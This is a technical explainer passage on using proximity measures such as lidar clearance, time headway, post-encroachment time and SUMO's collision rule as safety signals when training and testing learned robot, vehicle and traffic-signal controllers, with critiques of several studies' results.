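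Adding a fixed margin is simpler than changing the cost limit. Hao's simulated arm coped much better with unexpectedly thick pillars after training with a proximity penalty. The developer can estimate the necessary margin by adding the distance lost to delay, the likely increase in braking distance and the error in the lidar reading. But a narrow corridor may not have room for the margin, and a wider margin doesn't help if the lidar never detects the obstacle.

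Lowering the speed requires no extra room. If the example car slows from 2.4 to 1.2 metres per second, it travels 12 cm instead of 24 cm during a 0.1-second delay, and its braking distance falls from 72 cm to 18 cm. Low speed probably explains some of the success of the recent hardware tests, which were run at 0.3 to about 4 metres per second. Their collision results apply only to those speeds. A developer who wants to go faster should raise the limit in small steps and repeat the tests each time.

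### Testing and learning on the real car

Mixed real and virtual testing lets a real car respond to obstacles that can't damage it. In Samak and colleagues' system, a simulator tracks a real car as it drives and adds virtual vehicles around it. The car's motors, tyres and delays affect the result, so the test can reveal a braking problem before anyone risks a crash.

A collision with a virtual car is still calculated from overlap, so it depends on how accurately the system knows the real car's position. If that position is off by 5 cm, the system can record a 4 cm near miss as a collision. If the simulator also generates the lidar readings, the test leaves out the effects of reflections, dark surfaces and dust. The test is most useful as a step between simulation and driving among soft obstacles.

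Training can also continue on the car with a supervisor ready to take over, as in experiments by Kendall and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. The policy then learns from the real lidar and brakes, so nobody has to model their faults. But the penalty has to be based on the range-sensor proxy or the takeovers, and a good supervisor prevents most of the collisions that would show where the proxy is wrong.

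The takeovers can fill some of these gaps. If the supervisor stops the car in front of a glass door while the lidar shows open space, the log contains a danger that the proxy missed, and the developer should record it as a failure even though the car hit nothing. More training will help only if another of the policy's sensors can detect the glass.

Each update can also undo something the policy learned in simulation. Before using an updated policy, the developer can rerun the original simulated tests, including those for reversing and for rare obstacles the car hasn't yet encountered outside simulation.

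### A transfer check

A developer can check for all these problems by running the same course in the ordinary simulator, in the simulator with faults recorded from the real sensor, and on the car. In both simulations, the developer should run the car's proxy code on the simulated scans and log its output with the simulator's collision label and the true clearance. The real course needs soft obstacles, temporary bump sensors, and cameras to measure the true clearance.

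For each run, the developer records the smallest clearance, counting a contact as zero, and compares the whole range of values. The results might look like this:

| Test | Runs | Median smallest clearance | Lowest tenth of runs | Contacts | Contacts the proxy missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 500 | 24 cm | 15 cm or less | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation with recorded faults | 500 | 22 cm | 6 cm or less | 20 | 15 |
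| Real car | 50 | 14 cm | 2 cm or less | 4 | 3 |

Most runs don't have a fault at a critical moment, so the faults hardly change the median, but they make the worst runs much worse. The proxy misses 15 of the 20 resulting contacts because the missing beams cause errors in both the policy and the proxy. A developer who looked only at the proxy would see five contacts in 500 runs and might decide the policy was ready.

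On the real car, the median is another 8 cm lower. A drop this large in the median suggests a problem that affects nearly every approach, such as slow brakes. If the car was approaching the obstacles at 2.4 metres per second, an unmodelled delay of about 0.03 seconds would explain the drop. So would a braking distance 8 cm longer than the simulated one, or a lidar mounted 8 cm from the position given in the software.

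Repeating the simulated and real runs at half speed can distinguish between these explanations. If the lidar's position is wrong, the difference between simulation and hardware will stay at about 8 cm. If the cause is a delay, the difference will fall to about 4 cm, because the car travels half as far before responding. If the brakes are weaker than the simulated ones, the difference will fall to about 2 cm, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The developer can measure the lidar's position with a ruler before starting these runs, since telling 4 cm from 2 cm may take more than 50 of them.

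## Proximity signals in learned traffic control

A policy that controls several vehicles or a traffic signal can cause a collision between vehicles it doesn't drive. Suppose a learned car brakes sharply to keep its distance from an obstacle. The car behind it stops in time, but a third car hits the second from behind. The learned car's lidar can't detect the crash because the second car blocks its view, so the proxy records a safe stop. A badly timed traffic signal can cause the same kind of crash without being part of it.

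The developer also has to decide which vehicles to penalise. Penalising only the vehicles that touched teaches the learned car in this example nothing. Penalising all 500 learned cars in a network takes points from 499 that had no part in the crash, and the algorithm needs many crashes to identify which commands mattered. One compromise is to penalise only the learned vehicles that were nearby in the few seconds before the crash.

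Information shared between vehicles can fill in some of what a single car can't see. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) simulates robot vehicles that choose Stop or Go as they approach junctions without traffic lights. For every direction, each robot vehicle receives the queue length, the average waiting time, and whether vehicles from that direction are already in the junction. A real car couldn't measure all this with its own lidar, because the vehicles at the front of a queue hide those behind them.

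### Gap, time headway and post-encroachment time

The gap is the distance from a vehicle's front bumper to the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead. Time headway is the gap divided by the following vehicle's speed. Some traffic engineers measure headway from front bumper to front bumper, which includes the length of the vehicle ahead, so it's worth checking which definition a study uses.

A penalty based only on time to collision would miss the danger of following too closely at the same speed. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 30 m behind a lorry travelling at 15 metres per second. The time headway is 30/20 = 1.5 seconds, and the time to collision is 30/(20 − 15) = 6 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second with a gap of 5 m, the time to collision is infinite, but the headway is 0.25 seconds. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy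 Environments* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2025) gives typical human reaction times as 0.7 to 2 seconds, so a human driver would have almost no chance of avoiding a collision if the lorry braked hard.

Post-encroachment time, which applies to crossing paths, is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a car's rear bumper clears a crossing at 10.0 seconds and a cyclist arrives there at 11.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Songchitruksa and Tarko measured this interval in their intersection videos. Because it is known only once the second road user has arrived, it can be used to score a signal's decisions but not to warn road users.

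### SUMO's collision rule

Many studies of learned traffic control use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator whose default collision label is itself a proximity proxy. According to SUMO's *Safety* documentation page, the simulator registers a collision when the gap between vehicles on the same stretch of road falls below a vehicle's minimum gap, 2.5 m by default. This is meant to expose faults in the default driver model, which should never let the gap get that short.

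A setting called the minimum-gap factor lowers this threshold. When it is set to 0, SUMO counts a collision only when the bumpers meet or overlap. Developers can also set the factor separately for each vehicle type, as the sumo-user mailing list's *minGap Value* (2022) explains.

Changing the factor can reverse a comparison between two controllers. Suppose controller A produces 50 gaps below 2.5 m, of which 3 end in contact, and controller B produces 20, of which 5 end in contact. A has more recorded collisions than B at the default setting (50 versus 20) but fewer with the factor at 0 (3 versus 5).

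Whether the default rule counts a collision also depends on the minimum gap. If two cars stop 1 m apart, the rule counts a collision when the minimum gap is 2.5 m but not when it is 0.5 m. If a study gives robot and human-driven vehicles different minimum gaps, its collision rate could change with the mix of vehicles, even if they all drive equally close together.

SUMO checks for collisions between vehicles inside a junction only if the user turns on a separate option, which detects overlapping vehicle shapes. Without it, a study of junctions could count cars that queue too closely as collisions and miss cars that hit each other side-on.

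Physical collisions are also hard to produce with SUMO's ordinary drivers. In *Crashing vehicles intentionally* (2020), on the sumo-user mailing list, Jakob Erdmann advises a user to cause crashes by making the interval between vehicles' decisions longer than their desired time headway. He adds that if SUMO counts only physical contact as a collision, the driving error has to be larger, because the vehicle must first use up its minimum gap. A collision rate of zero may therefore be due more to the driver model than to the controller.

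### Collision rates in a 14-junction network

Liu and colleagues used SUMO to model 14 junctions in Colorado Springs. Signals controlled some junctions and robot vehicles controlled the others. A robot vehicle followed the learned policy within 30 m of a junction without signals and a standard car-following model elsewhere. The average wait was 6.17 seconds with signals at every junction and 5.09 seconds when robot vehicles made up 80% of traffic and controlled eight junctions. Liu and colleagues didn't report collisions.

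Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured collision rates in a 14-junction network. Fan trained the policy for 1,000 episodes in each setting, then ran 100 simulations of 1,000 seconds each. The collision rate was the number of vehicles involved in at least one collision divided by the number that departed, so a crash between two cars counts as two vehicles.

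The table shows some of the results with 7,897 vehicles. The baseline is presumably signals at all 14 junctions, as in the earlier study.

| Share of robot vehicles | 12 junctions without signals | 8 without signals | 4 without signals | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58% | 1.48% | 3.14% | 6.89% |
| 40% | 0.67% | 1.95% | 3.39% | 4.43% |
| 60% | 0.88% | 0.63% | 2.48% | 3.92% |
| 80% | 0.60% | 0.88% | 1.06% | 2.82% |

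Fan concludes that junctions controlled by robot vehicles are safer than those with conventional signals. The pattern is fairly consistent, but the baseline figures are hard to believe as rates of physical contact. The 6.89% rate under traffic lights would mean that about one vehicle in 15 collided in less than 17 minutes of driving.

SUMO's default collision rule might explain this. Fan's description of the experiments doesn't give the collision settings. With the defaults, the simulator would count cars that bunch up too closely at red lights as collisions but miss crashes inside junctions. This would make signals look worse and junctions without them look better. Repeating the simulations with the factor at 0 and the junction check on would show whether the result holds.

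The baseline also improves as the share of robot vehicles rises. If every junction in the baseline has signals, the learned policy controls none of them, and the cause of the improvement is unknown. The same cause, such as a difference in how SUMO models the two types of vehicle, may explain some of the improvement in the other columns.

Fan also tested two changes that traffic engineers expect to reduce crashes. Cutting the number of vehicles by a quarter, to 5,911, lowered the collision rate in 13 of the 20 combinations of layout and share of robot vehicles, but raised it in six of the ten combinations with 60% or 80% robot vehicles. Replacing left turns with straight movements lowered the rate in 14 of the 20 combinations, but raised it at every share of robot vehicles in the layout where ten junctions had no signals. The tables don't show how much the rates vary between runs, so some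 of these differences could be due to chance.

The published reward appears to contain a sign error that a developer could easily copy. It adds a safety term of −1 for a collision, multiplied by a weight that Fan specifies as negative. The product is positive, so the formula as printed rewards collisions. This is probably a misprint, since the reward in Liu and colleagues' study correctly subtracts 1 for a conflict.

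### Rewarding a signal for fewer conflicts

A signal controller can learn from conflicts instead of waiting for crashes. Sekar and Nezamoddini trained one at a simulated four-way junction with a cost of

total cost = w₁ × delay + w₂ × unfairness + w₃ × safety

where unfairness is the difference in waiting time between human-driven and automated vehicles. The safety cost is a weighted sum of red-light violations, time-to-collision conflicts and hard braking. Hard braking is useful here because a signal change can force a driver to brake sharply even if no other vehicle is close.

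The controller produced 3.58 safety violations per 100 vehicles, compared with 5.06 for fixed signal timing and 4.12 for another learned controller. Dividing by the number of vehicles matters because a signal could otherwise reduce violations by letting fewer cars through. Average delay was 24.1% lower than with fixed timing.

These results don't isolate the effect of the safety cost. The controller also assigned lanes and resolved conflicts between vehicles, and it was evaluated on time-to-collision events like those it was trained to avoid. The simulated automated vehicles shared their positions and intentions ten times a second without errors or noticeable delay. Real detectors would miss some vehicles and measure the speed of others inaccurately.

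*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict more narrowly, as a vehicle's time to collision with the vehicle ahead dropping below 1.5 seconds, and counts each vehicle at most once per one-hour episode. They measured conflicts because they consider SUMO traffic "collision-free by construction", with would-be crashes at junctions ending as emergency stops. This is hard to reconcile with Fan's collision rates unless Fan's figures consist mostly of short gaps or the learned Go commands bypassed SUMO's usual checks.

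Their measure covers only rear-end conflicts, which they regard as the main kind that signal control causes. It doesn't count right-angle near misses inside the junction. A developer who wants to include those needs post-encroachment time or a time to collision for crossing paths.

Al Rafi and colleagues also tested what happens when the training simulator can't calculate conflicts. They trained controllers in CityFlow, a faster traffic simulator, and used SUMO to stand in for the real world. In one test, the SUMO objective weighted conflicts four times as heavily as queues, but the controllers had trained on a reward with no conflict term. When transferred to SUMO without changes, they scored worse than controllers trained directly on the SUMO objective.

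The researchers then tried three ways of improving the training reward using only the total score from each SUMO run. Across the four objectives, only the method that estimated the hidden weights did better than leaving the reward unchanged. The other two did worse. Building a conflict measure into the simulator from the start is therefore better than trying to recover one from overall scores. A reward that includes this measure still needs a penalty for delay, because a signal that holds everyone at red produces very few conflicts.

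### How far a junction can see

A traffic signal in a simulator can receive an exact count of the vehicles on every approach, but a real detector covers only a limited distance. Al Rafi and colleagues cite ranges of a few metres to about 35 m for sensors buried in the road and roughly 60 m for video. They tested controllers trained with full information when detection was limited to the last 100, 50, 20 or 10 m before the stop line.

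The table gives average travel times in seconds for one of their two learned controllers.

| Network | No limit | 100 m | 50 m | 20 m | 10 m | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, 1 junction | 36 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 38 | 54 |
| Cologne, 1 junction | 55 | 59 | 56 | 68 | 84 | 114 |
| Tempe, 1 junction | 151 | 179 | 189 | 665 | 900 | 198 |
| Bullhead City, 1 junction | 127 | 2,333 | 2,336 | 2,330 | 2,491 | 183 |
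| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 359 | 951 | 1,083 | 1,419 | 1,558 | 559 |

Limiting the detection range made almost no difference at the quiet Ingolstadt junction. At Bullhead City, even a 100 m range led to gridlock, and only 81 vehicles got through in an hour. A fixed timer, which needs no detectors, did far better. The learned controller had probably been trained to respond to long queues, but with a limited range every queue appeared to end at the edge of the detection zone.

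Training with randomly varied detection ranges cut travel time at a 10 m range to 160 seconds in Tempe and 144 in Bullhead City, but raised it from 38 to 91 seconds in Ingolstadt. A developer should therefore test this training at each junction, including those where the original controller already works.

These tests measured travel time, but a short range would also limit a conflict detector. Two cars 4.3 m long with half a metre between them take up 9.1 m, so a 10 m zone barely fits two cars and the gap between them. At the simulated speed limit of 13.4 m/s, a car crosses the zone in 0.75 seconds, so the detector would track it for only half of the 1.5 seconds that define a conflict.

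Lidar mounted beside the road can cover more of the junction and measure gaps between vehicles that carry no sensors. Researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno, have used it to identify near-crashes between vehicles and pedestrians. The software removes the fixed background, groups the remaining points into road users and tracks each group from scan to scan. It can calculate time to collision or post-encroachment time from these tracks.

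A roadside lidar has blind areas. If the sensor is 5 m above the ground and a lorry 3.5 m tall stops 20 m away, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall behind the lorry is completely hidden until about 44 m from the sensor. A second lidar on the opposite corner could cover much of this area if the software matches the two sensors' tracks correctly. If the software mismatches them, it may count one pedestrian as two people standing dangerously close together.

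With ten scans a second, the software may register each road user's arrival or departure up to 0.1 seconds late, so a post-encroachment time of 1.2 seconds could come out as anything from 1.1 to 1.3. This is accurate enough to find close passes but not to distinguish an interval of 0.05 seconds from contact. Video of the shortest intervals can show whether contact occurred.

### Learned gap control on robots and a highway

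Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined small physical robots with simulated cars. Each robot had a copy in CARLA that followed its movements, so physical and simulated vehicles could respond to each other. A central computer decided the order in which vehicles crossed each merging point and sent each one information about the vehicles it had to avoid. This helps with the limited view from a single vehicle, but only if the others share their positions, which human-driven cars generally don't do.

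On a straight road, each vehicle had to satisfy

distance to the vehicle ahead − φ × speed − δ ≥ 0

where φ is a response time and δ is a minimum distance between the centres of the vehicles. If φ is 0.5 seconds and δ is 0.6 m, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second has to stay 1.1 m from the one ahead. With robots 30 cm long, this leaves a gap of 0.8 m between them.

The training loss included a penalty for breaking this rule, and a safety filter enforced it during training and testing. The filter changed the proposed command as little as possible while limiting how quickly the spare distance could shrink. The network learned the proposed command and how strictly the filter should apply its limits.

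After training the controller in CARLA, the researchers fine-tuned it on 12 vehicles, five of them physical robots. After two updates, each using one episode of driving, the training loss returned to about the level it had reached in simulation. In tests with 5, 10 and 12 vehicles, more than half of them physical, every vehicle reached its destination without a collision. Two hand-tuned versions of the controller succeeded 50% to 77% of the time.

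Those hand-tuned versions also had a safety filter, so the filter alone didn't ensure success. The success rate doesn't separate crashes from vehicles that got stuck, so some of the failures may have been stuck vehicles. Ahmad and colleagues also found that adding errors to the position and motion readings increased collisions, and that estimating positions from camera and lidar data reduced those collisions.

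The robots carried real lidars, but the readings of their surroundings came from simulated copies of the robots in CARLA. The fine-tuning could therefore correct for real motors, tyres and delays, but not for real lidar errors.

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, which included researchers from Berkeley, ran a much larger test of learned gap control. It sent 100 cars into morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The policy used the car's own speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. The cars' existing forward radar measured the gap.

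The Berkeley researchers' 2025 account describes a training reward based mainly on saving fuel. A car trained only to save fuel can learn to stop on the highway, so they added minimum and maximum gaps that changed with the traffic. On most of the cars, the policy worked through the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control, which still managed the following distance and so acted as a safety filter. The researchers used overhead cameras to track the surrounding traffic and estimate its fuel use, which appeared to be lower close behind the controlled cars. They didn't try to measure a collision rate, and 100 cars over a few days would have provided very little evidence about one.

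None of these controllers learned from a lidar-based collision proxy on a public road. The highway cars used radar, the robots used simulated lidar in a laboratory, and the junction controllers ran only in simulation. Roadside lidar has detected near misses in real traffic, but training a traffic-signal controller on those detections would be a separate experiment. A cautious first step would be to have the learned controller propose signal changes at a real junction while the existing controller still operates the lights, and to check the lidar's conflict counts against video.
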